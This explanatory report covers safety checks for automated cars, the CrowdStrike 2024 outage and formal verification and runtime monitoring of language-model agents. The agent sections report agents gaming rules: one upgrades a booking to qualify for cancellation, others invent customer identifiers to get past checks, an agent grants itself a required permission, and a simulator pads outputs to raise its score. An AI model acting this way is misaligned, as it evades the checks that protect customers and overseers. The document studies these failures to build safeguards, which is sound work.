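If the front car braked immediately, it would stop with its rear 20 + 14.4 = 34.4 metres ahead of the automated car's present position. The automated car needs 21.6 metres to stop, so it can drive 12.8 metres before braking, which takes about 1.1 seconds. The checker therefore accepts the first 1.1 seconds of the trajectory, followed by full braking.

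If the front car is still driving at 12 m/s in the next cycle, the checker repeats the calculation and the braking point moves forward. If the front car brakes and the planner crashes at the same moment, the automated car follows the stored manoeuvre and stops just behind the other car. (A real system would add a margin for measurement errors.)

A car can start swerving later than it would have to start braking and still avoid a collision. At the tests' limit of 8 m/s² sideways acceleration, moving over one lane takes about 1.2 seconds, including the delay. In that time the automated car gains only 3.8 metres on the braking car, so a gap of 3.8 metres is enough if the next lane is free. Pek and Althoff's software still tries braking first, because passengers generally prefer it.

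### Foam dummies and Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff report 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In some, they used a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side without reacting to obstacles. The car still stopped in front of a foam vehicle in its lane. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated.

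The car remained safe in all 127 experiments. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.4%, which would be far too high for a car on public roads. But the case for safety depends on the proof, and the experiments test whether the proof's assumptions hold on a real vehicle. They showed, for instance, that the car could follow the planned emergency manoeuvres even though the software used a simplified model of how a car moves.

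A safe checker could still be useless if it kept stopping the car. To test for this, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human in dense traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, then ran the checker on the recordings as if the driver were the planner. On the drive with the most rejections, the checker rejected 101 of 6,157 trajectories, or 1.6%.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Researchers' verdict |
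|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| The software found no fail-safe trajectory, though one existed | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle had left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

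Rejecting a trajectory because of uncertainty is sensible, but it doesn't show that the situation was dangerous. If those 18 cases count as false alarms too, about 70% of the rejections were unnecessary. The breakdown covers only rejections, so it gives no rate for the more serious error of accepting an unsafe trajectory.

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly have noticed. As with any test in shadow mode, the recordings can't show how drivers behind would have reacted.

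Pek also tested the method in simulation with a learned planner. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, chose every 3.5 seconds whether to change lanes on a busy motorway. It had no collisions in ten runs of about eight minutes when the checker restricted its choices, but crashed in nine of the ten when the checker was off, after 193 seconds on average. The checker can therefore make a bad planner safe in simulation, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the agent had apparently trained with the checker on. Pek notes that an agent behind a checker need not learn to avoid collisions, so one trained without a checker might have crashed less often.

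### Fitting the check into 50 milliseconds

In the three driving experiments that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds. In the Munich recordings, prediction took an average of 20.1 milliseconds and planning the fail-safe trajectory took another 16.1, for a total of about 36. That average fits into a 50-millisecond cycle, but the check takes longer when more road users are nearby.

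In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by starting with a coarse check that errs on the side of rejection and refining it if time allows. If time runs out, the car can use the coarse result. Another option is to do some of the work before the journey. *Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes a system that builds trajectories from short pieces of driving that engineers have already verified, so the car can look up results instead of calculating them. JPL similarly replaced the calculation of heating times on Perseverance with a table.

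In Pek and Althoff's design, a check that finishes late has the same effect as a rejection, because the car can still use its stored manoeuvre. A slow checker therefore causes unnecessary braking but not a collision.

### Autoware's weaker check

Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving, includes a simpler checker. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator*, the checker runs last in the planning software, before the trajectory goes to the car's controller. Separate modules check the trajectory's age, its shape, and the risk of collision at intersections and with vehicles behind.

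By default, the validator publishes an invalid trajectory unchanged and sends an error message so that other software can react. The documentation is inconsistent about the other options. The introduction lists two, which are to stop publishing or to publish the last valid trajectory. The table of settings omits the option to stop publishing and adds one to publish the last valid trajectory with a gentle stop.

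Publishing the last valid trajectory resembles Pek and Althoff's fallback but is much weaker. Their stored trajectory ends in a safe state, and their method has already checked it against everything that others might legally do. Autoware's last valid trajectory has only passed the validator's checks for an earlier moment. If it continues at 12 m/s and the car in front has since braked, following the trajectory could cause a crash. The gentle stop may not help either, because at its default deceleration of 1 m/s², stopping from 12 m/s takes at least 72 metres, compared with 18 metres at 4 m/s².

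### What the guarantee depends on

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. The checker allows for errors in a detected cyclist's position and speed, but it can't account for a cyclist the sensors miss completely. The planner and the checker use the same model of the surroundings, so a missed cyclist would be a common-cause error, like the faulty synthetic CT that both Ethos and Mobius3D relied on. Separate sensors for the checker would help, although fog or low sun could affect both sets.

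The guarantee also depends on other people driving legally, and even then Pek and Althoff promise only that the automated car won't cause a collision. If an oncoming driver crosses the centre line, the software stops assuming that this driver will obey the rule against crossing and predicts a wider range of movements, but by then the car may have no way to avoid a crash. Pek and Althoff point out that the manufacturer could show afterwards that someone else had broken the rules, which may settle who is liable but doesn't make the passengers safer.

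Even when a checker considers only legal behaviour, engineers have to choose a maximum braking rate for other vehicles. The driving tests used 5 m/s², but Pek and colleagues used 8 m/s² in their simulated scenarios. In the worked example, a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 9 metres, so the smallest safe gap rises from 7.2 to 12.6 metres. A checker set to 5 m/s² would accept a gap of 8 metres, and the automated car would hit a front car that braked at 8 m/s². Setting the checker to 8 m/s² avoids this, but it then rejects more trajectories in dense traffic.

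The fallback must also be available and safe. Pek and colleagues propose storing the fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so that the car can still follow it if the main computer fails. The car also needs working brakes and steering, and somewhere to stop. Deep Space 1 could idle indefinitely without harm, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. In one of Pek's scenarios, another vehicle cuts in and brakes while an obstacle blocks the next lane, and the car can avoid a crash only by using the shoulder. Pek recommends that the law allow automated cars to do this in emergencies.

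Finally, the proof covers only collisions. The car could still block an ambulance, brake so often that passengers feel sick, or never reach its destination. The proof would hold even if the checker rejected every trajectory from the start and the car stayed parked.

### Why the planner still needs testing

According to Pek and colleagues, manufacturers would not have to certify a planner behind such a checker and could change it at any time without making the car less safe. Under the conditions above, this is true of collisions the car would cause, but not of its behaviour in general. A worse planner would trigger the fallback more often, and the assumptions could fail during any emergency manoeuvre.

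Planner tests can catch problems that a collision checker is not designed to prevent, such as excessive braking, staying in the passing lane too long, and running out of time. These are among the result categories in a case study from the teaching text *Validation of Control & Planning*, in which testers vary the speed of a vehicle ahead and the initial distance to it. Other categories concern safety, such as collisions and passing too close.

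More recent research on monitoring learned planners is still at an early stage. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, present a supervisor for planners that are too complex to certify, including learned ones. It runs on a separate processor from the main driving computer. It rejects trajectories with impossible accelerations or turns, and gives a negative verdict if no trajectory arrives in time. The researchers consider long gaps between trajectories dangerous because the car cannot react to changes in traffic during them. They cite a benchmark that gives automated cars at most 100 milliseconds to respond, whereas people take 700 to 1,500.

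In a comparison over 800 evaluations, their supervisor took 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory on average and never more than 1.2. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.5. The researchers prefer the slower processor because its timing is predictable, which matters more than average speed when there is a deadline.

These times are much shorter than Pek and Althoff's, but Moller and colleagues have not yet included a collision check, partly because the small processor lacks the computing power. The fallback was also unfinished, and the tests used recorded trajectories. Message delivery between the two computers sometimes added delays that the times above exclude. The researchers plan tests with hardware in the loop and then in a vehicle, so the supervisor itself still has to go through graduated-fidelity testing.

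Whole-vehicle tests are also needed to find out whether the checker's assumptions are true. The teaching text describes testers who disrupt the simulated satellite positioning and measure how far the car's estimated position drifts, to decide when the car should slow down. They also measure the delay between an obstacle's appearance and the car's response. Braking needs to be tested too. If worn tyres on a wet road allow only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, the car in the worked example needs 27.6 metres to stop, not 21.6. The checker would then underestimate the stopping distance by 6 metres every time it planned an emergency stop from that speed, whichever planner had produced the trajectory.

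## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a tested program received new content

On 19 July 2024, a checker with a wrong assumption about a file let through a CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives this estimate and puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines.

The computers were running Falcon, a security program made by the US company CrowdStrike. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike had tested the sensor at length, and customers had used it for months. The update changed only the sensor's instructions about what to look for, not its code.

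People at CrowdStrike, not an AI planner, wrote the new instructions, and Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that AI had not made the decision to release them. But CrowdStrike had much the same problem as people who use an AI planner. Its stable program received new instructions 10 to 12 times a day, too often to run every test on each set. So the company tested the program thoroughly and then trusted any instructions that passed an automatic check.

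### Two ways to update one program

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release paths. The path for new sensor software resembled a testing ladder. Engineers tested the software's parts separately and together, then measured its performance and stress-tested it. CrowdStrike's staff used it first, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

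The other path was for "Rapid Response Content", which gives the sensor information about new attack techniques. Engineers write this content as rules, each filling in a template built into the sensor. An automatic program, the Content Validator, checked the finished file. CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers "in one session", according to Meyers's testimony in *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). On each computer, the sensor's Content Interpreter read the file and compared its rules with activity on the machine.

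Meyers explained that CrowdStrike had not treated content as code because it was only configuration information. The file contained no code, but it determined which parts of the sensor's code would run. Microsoft certified each sensor version using the content files current at the time, so its certification also could not cover rules that CrowdStrike would write months later.

### Four rules that worked

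On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for the template, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the automated tests missed the mismatch because all 12 of their fixed cases had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts any value, in the 21st field. The interpreter therefore did not need to read the 21st input, and its absence caused no error.

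On 5 March, engineers stress-tested the template with a rule designed to match any possible value. This is a sensible way to check whether a template overloads a computer, but it could not expose a missing value. The template passed, and CrowdStrike released the first real rule the same day. Three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, and none needed the 21st input.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gives three grounds for releasing two further rules on 19 July: the March test, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. The last of these is weak even on generous assumptions. If the four rules were a random sample of all the rules that engineers might write for the template, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be

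1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

The four rules had run on customers' computers for months, but that gave little evidence about how a fifth would behave. They were also not a random sample. None of them used the 21st field, so a thousand more like them would also have worked. Ladkin and Littlewood's program with a hidden maintenance mode had a misleadingly clean record for the same reason.

"All-values" tests like Remote Agent's, which changed one parameter at a time, would probably have found the fault. Testing this template that way would have taken 21 cases, each with a specific pattern in a different field. CrowdStrike has since created such tests for all its templates.

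### How a missing value stopped the computer

One of the two rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the definitions, which specified 21 inputs, and accepted it. The screen where engineers wrote the rules used the same definitions, so it would not have warned them either. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, but the validator seems to have correctly applied a wrong specification.

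The crash then happened in these steps:

1. Windows notified the sensor of activity involving a named pipe.
2. The sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input.
3. The new rule told the interpreter to compare the 21st input with a pattern.
4. The interpreter did not check the length of the list. It read the next location in memory, just past the end, and took the number there for an address.
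5. It checked only that the number was not zero, and then tried to read from that address, which was invalid.
6. Windows shut down with a blue error screen.

The error stopped the whole computer because the interpreter ran in the kernel, the central part of the operating system. In an ordinary program, it would have crashed only that program. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but according to the Windows crash report, normal error handling cannot catch this kind of fault.

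CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, points out that these 78 minutes were the length of the delivery, not of the outage. The sensor had already saved the file to disk, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted and could not receive a correction in the normal way.

At first, people had to repair machines by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July, and about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Meanwhile, airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Two years later, CrowdStrike's financial guidance still had a separate item for costs and recoveries from the incident.

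### What would have stopped it, and how long it would have taken

Several safeguards would have prevented or reduced the outage. CrowdStrike has not published how long each takes, so the delays below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Effect on 19 July | Delay for each new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare defined and supplied inputs when building the sensor | No mismatch, so no crash | None |
| Check the length of the list in the interpreter (a bounds check) | No crash, but the new rule would not have worked properly | None |
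| Run the new file on one real computer | The test computer would almost certainly have crashed | Minutes |
| Release the file in stages | Only the first group would have crashed | Hours or days |

The first two take engineers some work once and then protect against every later file. A bounds check is a small runtime monitor. It can't make a bad rule useful, but a failed rule is much better than a computer that won't start, even if nobody notices the failure and customers lack protection they think they have.

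The most striking omission is the test run on one computer. The Stack, a technology news site, took the preliminary review to show that CrowdStrike had relied on the validator instead of testing on the kind of machines its customers use. CrowdStrike had run the template's first rule in a test environment but did not do the same for each later rule. If a run takes ten minutes, testing 12 updates a day would take one computer two hours.

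An extra ten minutes' delay would rarely make much difference to customers, though an extra day might. CrowdStrike wrote in a 2026 press release that attackers' fastest "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from one computer to others on the network, was 27 seconds. No update written after such an attack starts can arrive in time to stop it. A delay matters to customers whom attackers target later with the same technique, but those customers have already been unprotected for as long as it took engineers to notice the technique and write a rule.

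CrowdStrike's accounts of how urgent the 19 July update was also differ. Technical documentation quoted by SecurityWeek describes it as a response to malicious named pipes that attackers were already using, while the preliminary review says it was meant to gather data on possible new techniques. If the review is more accurate, a few hours' delay would have done little harm. A company could reasonably release a rule against a spreading attack faster than one that collects data, but it should run both on a real computer first.

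Staged release also predated the outage. Swalwell told the hearing that a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had caused blue screens in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, developed a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and removed code from the kernel. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* calls phased release customary. Meyers, however, said he did not believe that treating content as code was standard in the industry. Both may be right if companies commonly stage releases of their software but not of their threat updates.

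### The changes, and whether they have held

CrowdStrike first addressed the specific fault. It made the tool that builds the sensor check the number of inputs, added bounds checks to the interpreter, and corrected the sensor code to supply all 21 inputs. Until customers had the corrected sensor, the validator allowed only wildcards in the 21st field. Deep Space 1's review board had often preferred this kind of workaround.

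More broadly, CrowdStrike began testing every new rule before release and then sending it out in stages, or "rings". The company uses the content internally first, then sends it to early adopters before general release. Customers can choose to wait longer or refuse an update. CrowdStrike watches each ring for crashes, false alarms and slow performance before moving to the next. The company was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

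By July 2025 CrowdStrike also had a better fallback. Its *One Year Later* (2025) reports that sensors can detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode. Customers can keep a computer on a particular version of the content, or set different schedules for test machines and critical ones. Outside experts regularly review the code.

The sensor still uses the kernel. Meyers argued that security software needs this access to see what is happening on the computer, block attacks and stop intruders from disabling the software. heise online thinks CrowdStrike could have found a better technical solution, even on Windows. CrowdStrike says it is exploring ways to do more outside the kernel as Microsoft makes them available.

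No comparable CrowdStrike outage seems to have occurred by autumn 2026, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If a company releases r updates a year and goes T years without an outage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(rT) outages per update, or 3/T a year, however many updates it releases. About 2.2 years without an outage are therefore compatible with one every nine months. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike had, by its own account, gone a decade without such an incident. Even that record was compatible with an outage roughly every three years, assuming conditions had stayed the same.

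The changes themselves are better evidence. A bounds check prevents this kind of crash whichever rule triggers it, and a test run should expose any file that crashes most computers. However, most public information about the changes comes from CrowdStrike, and there seems to be no published independent test of how well they work together.

### Why staged release needs many similar targets

Staged release replaces some pre-release testing with observation of the first users. It is especially useful for faults that affect only a small fraction of computers. Suppose an update crashes one computer in 1,000 because of an unusual combination of hardware and software. Testing it on ten varied computers in a laboratory has about a 1% chance of triggering the crash. If the first ring has 3,000 computers, the chance is 95%, provided they are a representative sample.

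In a staged release, a faulty update still harms the first users. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed on 19 July, 85,000 would still have gone down. Meyers recommended early access for customers' test systems and a longer wait for critical ones. The critical systems would then run on older threat information, so the computers that most need protection may get it last. If the test systems differ too much from the critical ones, a fault may not appear until the update reaches the critical systems.

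Each CrowdStrike content file was new, like a one-off plan, but it went to millions of computers, so a few could have tested it before the rest received it. A plan that people carry out once on one target has no such first ring. JPL could not send a hundred other rovers between the sand ripples before Perseverance, and a hospital cannot try a patient's radiotherapy plan for the day on other patients first. Driving the first ten metres of a route and then stopping to look is useful, but it reveals little about the ground a hundred metres further on.

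Staged release can still help with a planner that many people use. A company can give a new version to a few customers and assess the quality of its plans before releasing it to everyone, but each plan also needs its own check.

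## Language-model agents whose plans are checked before any tool is called

When an airline customer asks an online assistant run by a language model to cancel a booking and refund the fare, the model makes a plan for that customer alone. The customer expects an answer within seconds, and no early adopters can try the plan first, as they now do with CrowdStrike's updates. The airline can still check the plan before the assistant acts on it, provided the model has written it down.

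### From a request to tool calls

A language model only produces text. To let it act, programmers connect it to tools, which are functions that look up a booking, change a database or send an email. The model receives the customer's request, the company's policy and a description of each tool. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a booking number. An ordinary program runs the call and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing either another call or a final answer. The model and the software around it are together called an agent.

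An agent may not write a plan at all, and may instead choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. When agents do write plans, those plans vary more than a scheduler's. Perseverance's On Board Planner arranges activities that people have already defined, following the same steps each time. An agent chooses the tools, their order and their inputs in response to requests that customers can phrase however they like. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random.

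Trial and error is a poor way to test a plan. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate computers, points out that many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo.

### Rules and sub-plans prepared once

*SOTERIA* (2026), by He, Desai and colleagues at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, describes a system that makes an agent write its plan in a form that a program can check. The researchers do part of the work only once for each field, such as airline bookings.

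They start with the company's written policy. A language model drafts formal rules from it, and people then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the draft and adding what is missing. Some of the rules are tool contracts, which state what must be true of a tool's inputs before a call and of its result afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. Other rules, called policy specifications, restrict the sequence of calls. One of them allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after a tool called No-Flown has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any of the flights:

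Every Cancel call comes after a No-Flown call that returned "true" for the same reservation.

Another specification requires the amount of a refund to come from the reservation record, so that the model cannot make up a figure.

The system also prepares sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding, verifies each one once, and gives it a contract. For the customer in the example, the model only has to join the two sub-plans, and the verifier can use their contracts without examining their steps again. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write every step itself.

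### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose the policy allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking if the customer has not flown any of the flights. The model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

SOTERIA represents the plan as a transition system, a diagram of states joined by possible steps. Each step makes at most one tool call, and a condition can determine which step comes next. The plan can therefore allow for results that are not yet known, such as the age of the booking.

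The system then translates the plan for Dafny, a program that tries to prove that a condition holds for every possible value. Dafny checks three properties:

- **Tool preconditions:** Every call must have inputs that its contract allows.
- **Progress:** The plan must never get stuck. The conditions "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have had no next step.
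- **Policy compliance:** The translation keeps a record of the calls along every path through the plan, and Dafny compares the record with the specifications wherever a path ends. The path that ends in a cancellation contains a Cancel call but no No-Flown call, so the plan fails.

Before the agent calls any tool, SOTERIA sends the error back to the model, which can add the No-Flown check and make the cancellation depend on its result. In the main experiments, the model could retry up to eight times. If the plan still failed, the agent proceeded with the best partly verified version and a warning about the rules Dafny had not proved.

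Simulating the faulty plan on a sample booking could easily have missed the mistake. If the customer had booked 12 hours earlier and not flown, the simulation would have ended in a valid cancellation. Dafny's proof covers every booking that fits the contracts, not only the samples a tester chose.

The model can still depart from a verified plan. By default, SOTERIA shows the agent the remaining steps as a flowchart but lets it call other tools. A runtime monitor therefore checks each call against the specifications and the calls already made. If the agent tries to cancel without calling No-Flown, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason, and the flowchart shows the agent how to continue. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it would also block harmless calls, such as looking up a second booking that the customer has just mentioned.

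### What the tests showed

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models. The tasks included 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 involving files, documents and command lines. For comparison, they ran the same models with no safeguard, with a second language model judging each call, and with two rule-based monitors.

SOTERIA's conformance, the share of tasks without a specification violation, was 100%, while no alternative exceeded 93%. SOTERIA also completed more tasks without a violation than the alternatives did. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

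The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations. If the monitor works, conformance has to be 100%. The researchers also added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks, which gives a better idea of what each contributes:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | GPT-5.4-mini: completed without violation | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: completed without violation |
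|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With Dafny verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan beforehand made little difference by itself. With 50 tasks, two percentage points is one task. Most of the improvement came with the monitor, perhaps because a blocked agent could use the verified plan to find another way. The table has no row for the monitor without a verified plan, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

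The gain in completed tasks also depends on the set-up. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, SOTERIA completed an average of 51% of the airline tasks without a violation, and one of the rule-based monitors completed 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. With no safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the file and document tasks, but only 12% without a violation. With SOTERIA it completed 19%. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off, but a user who only wanted the work finished would have been worse off with SOTERIA on these tasks.

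The checks are quick enough for a conversation. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and the slowest 1% of turns took at least 5 to 8 seconds. JPL's engineers, by contrast, could spend hours on one of Claude's routes for Perseverance. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA raised the cost of an airline task from about $0.32 with no safeguard to $0.80, because it made a new plan at every turn. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each, it lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

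### Correct plans with bad results

Dafny and the monitor both depend on the same specifications, so a mistake in a specification affects both. Writing and checking the specifications took a few hours per benchmark, but when He and colleagues audited their results, they still found and corrected wrong and missing ones. A company would often discover such mistakes only after they had affected customers.

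Leaving the translation to a language model would be worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which a model translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations followed the rules of the language, but only 25% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34%.

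Dafny also assumes that each tool does what its contract specifies. If No-Flown reads an out-of-date flight record, it may return "true" for a customer who has already flown. The monitor also checks results against the contracts, but "true" is a valid result, so the monitor would allow the cancellation.

Even with correct specifications and reliable tools, an agent can follow every written rule and still cause harm. For example, an agent that misunderstands the customer can make every required check and then cancel the wrong booking. With GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA broke no rule on the shop tasks but completed only 35% of them. The percentages don't show whether the agent did nothing or made the wrong change in the other 65%.

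An agent can also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In one airline task, an agent with no safeguard upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full marks because the reservation ended up cancelled. According to He and colleagues, SOTERIA's monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the No-Flown check had passed. They don't claim it would have blocked the upgrade, and their two specifications for cancellations accept any business-class reservation, including one upgraded just to qualify.

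Blocking bad actions may also achieve little if the agent has no good alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents kept making up new customer identifiers to get past the checks. SOTERIA did much better on related benchmarks, perhaps because it shows a blocked agent what to do next, but the earlier study used different and mostly weaker models. Dantas and colleagues give its result their lowest rating for certainty, as they do for seven of the field's nine main claims.

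### Plans that change during execution

Dantas and colleagues explain that a static check, made before execution, requires a finite plan fixed in advance. One static checker can check workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. But most agents decide what to do as results arrive, so the checker has no complete workflow to check. A runtime monitor can handle new actions, but it can't check actions the agent hasn't chosen yet, so it may allow a first step that leaves no permissible second step.

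SOTERIA reduces this problem by writing branches for different results and planning again whenever the customer replies. Its proof covers only the plan for the current turn. Dafny can't check plans that contain loops, so an agent that has to keep searching until it finds a cheaper flight would need a different form of plan. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can involve hundreds.

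### Trying each action on a shadow copy

Another approach is to try out each action just before the agent takes it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in a simulated world. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system applies the call's effects to a shadow copy of that world, checks the resulting state and rolls the copy back. It carries out the call only if the result was acceptable.

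In the main example, an agent plans the evacuation of military casualties. It obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then changes the cargo list, where a free-text note mentions ammunition. Each call is permissible by itself, but an aircraft with that marking may not carry ammunition across the line. To detect this, the system combines three monitors: one for locations and data transfers, one for the order and timing of actions, and one for the content of texts.

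The researchers designed nine attacks for this field and nine similar ones for military supplies. All of them succeeded without a monitor, and 78% succeeded against any one monitor. With all three monitors and the stricter of two blocking policies, none succeeded, and the system blocked no legitimate sequence of calls. It again made no mistakes in 400 randomised scenarios for each field, but these scenarios were variations on the researchers' own designs. Each check took about five microseconds on average.

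The safeguard reduced the number of completed missions. A simple scripted planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77% of 400 simulated evacuations, but delivered the casualty's record every time. With the safeguard, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of evacuations. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the failures to cases in which no permitted destination was available. Their figures don't quite match, because they count 79 cases with no permitted route but only 60 failures. The difference may be due to records that contained nothing that needed protection.

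The test with a language model was much smaller. A small model received malicious instructions in 12 runs without the safeguard and 12 with it. It reached a forbidden state in six of the runs without the safeguard and none of the runs with it. The researchers give an upper bound of about 24% on the failure rate with the safeguard.

The researchers also attacked their own system and found two ways around it. Three tools could create or copy a record without triggering the location check, so an agent could place a protected record directly in a forbidden system. The agent could also grant itself the permission a rule required. The rules were correct but did not cover every tool that could produce the forbidden effect. The researchers fixed both problems and added a test of every tool that can place a record.

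Actions are easy to undo in a simulation. An airline could copy its booking database and test a cancellation there, but the copy would have to include every system that the real cancellation affects. Even then, the airline couldn't learn from it how a customer would react to an email, or whether another customer would take the last seat during the test.

### Simulators that predict what a tool will do

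Some tools belong to other companies or are too complicated to copy, so researchers have trained language models to predict a tool's response. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the agent chooses an action and a second model predicts what the agent would see next.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports one of the largest efforts to simulate how an agent's environment will respond, based on more than 10 million recorded interactions with search engines, command lines, phones and other environments. On 2,170 test cases, another language model compared the predictions with the real outputs and scored them for factual accuracy, consistency and other qualities. The best simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 58.3. These scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy was the weakest of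 the qualities scored. During training, the simulator also learned to raise its score by adding phrases saying that operations had completed successfully. The team took steps to prevent this, because a simulator that did it would be poor at checking plans.

A convincing response can also hide a wrong prediction of what has changed. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven language models the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's program code. The models had to predict both the tool's response and the changes to the system. All seven were almost perfect at recognising when nothing would change, and much worse when something did. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

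| Changes caused by the call | Response exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

With one or two changes, the model predicted the response correctly in 80% of cases but the new database state in only 22%. A checker that read only the response would often approve a prediction that was wrong about the database. Some tools return almost no response, for instance when they delete a file.

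The table probably understates what such models can do. The models answered without extended reasoning, and their predictions had to match the new state exactly, even though some values, such as clock times, may be impossible to infer from the information given. Liu and colleagues also trained a small specialised model that predicted new states better than all seven. But the test was easier than real use in one way, because a real agent may not have the tool's code or a complete description of the current state.

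Simulators written in ordinary code are a better basis for a check where someone can build them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes their state changes as more reliable than those from language models alone. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests such simulators by comparing coded copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Including failures is sensible because a simulator that handles only successful calls can't show an agent when a call would fail.

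Skill at completing tasks also doesn't prove that a model can predict their effects. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained agents with either the correct next observation or a mismatched one. The mismatched training made predictions much less accurate but barely changed how many tasks the agents completed.

A company cannot rely on an agent to consult a simulator when told to. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), GPT-5 sometimes completed a whole task without using the simulator, even when instructed to consult it before every action. A program outside the model therefore has to run any compulsory check. The paper also found that making agents use a simulator generally led to worse results than leaving it optional.

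### Whether a company can validate the model once

Checking every action would matter less if a company could test the agent thoroughly once and then trust it. Running enough tests would not be very hard. At SOTERIA's price for airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 would cost about $2,400, not counting the work of writing the tasks and judging the results. It is harder to make sure the agent and its tasks stay the same after the tests.

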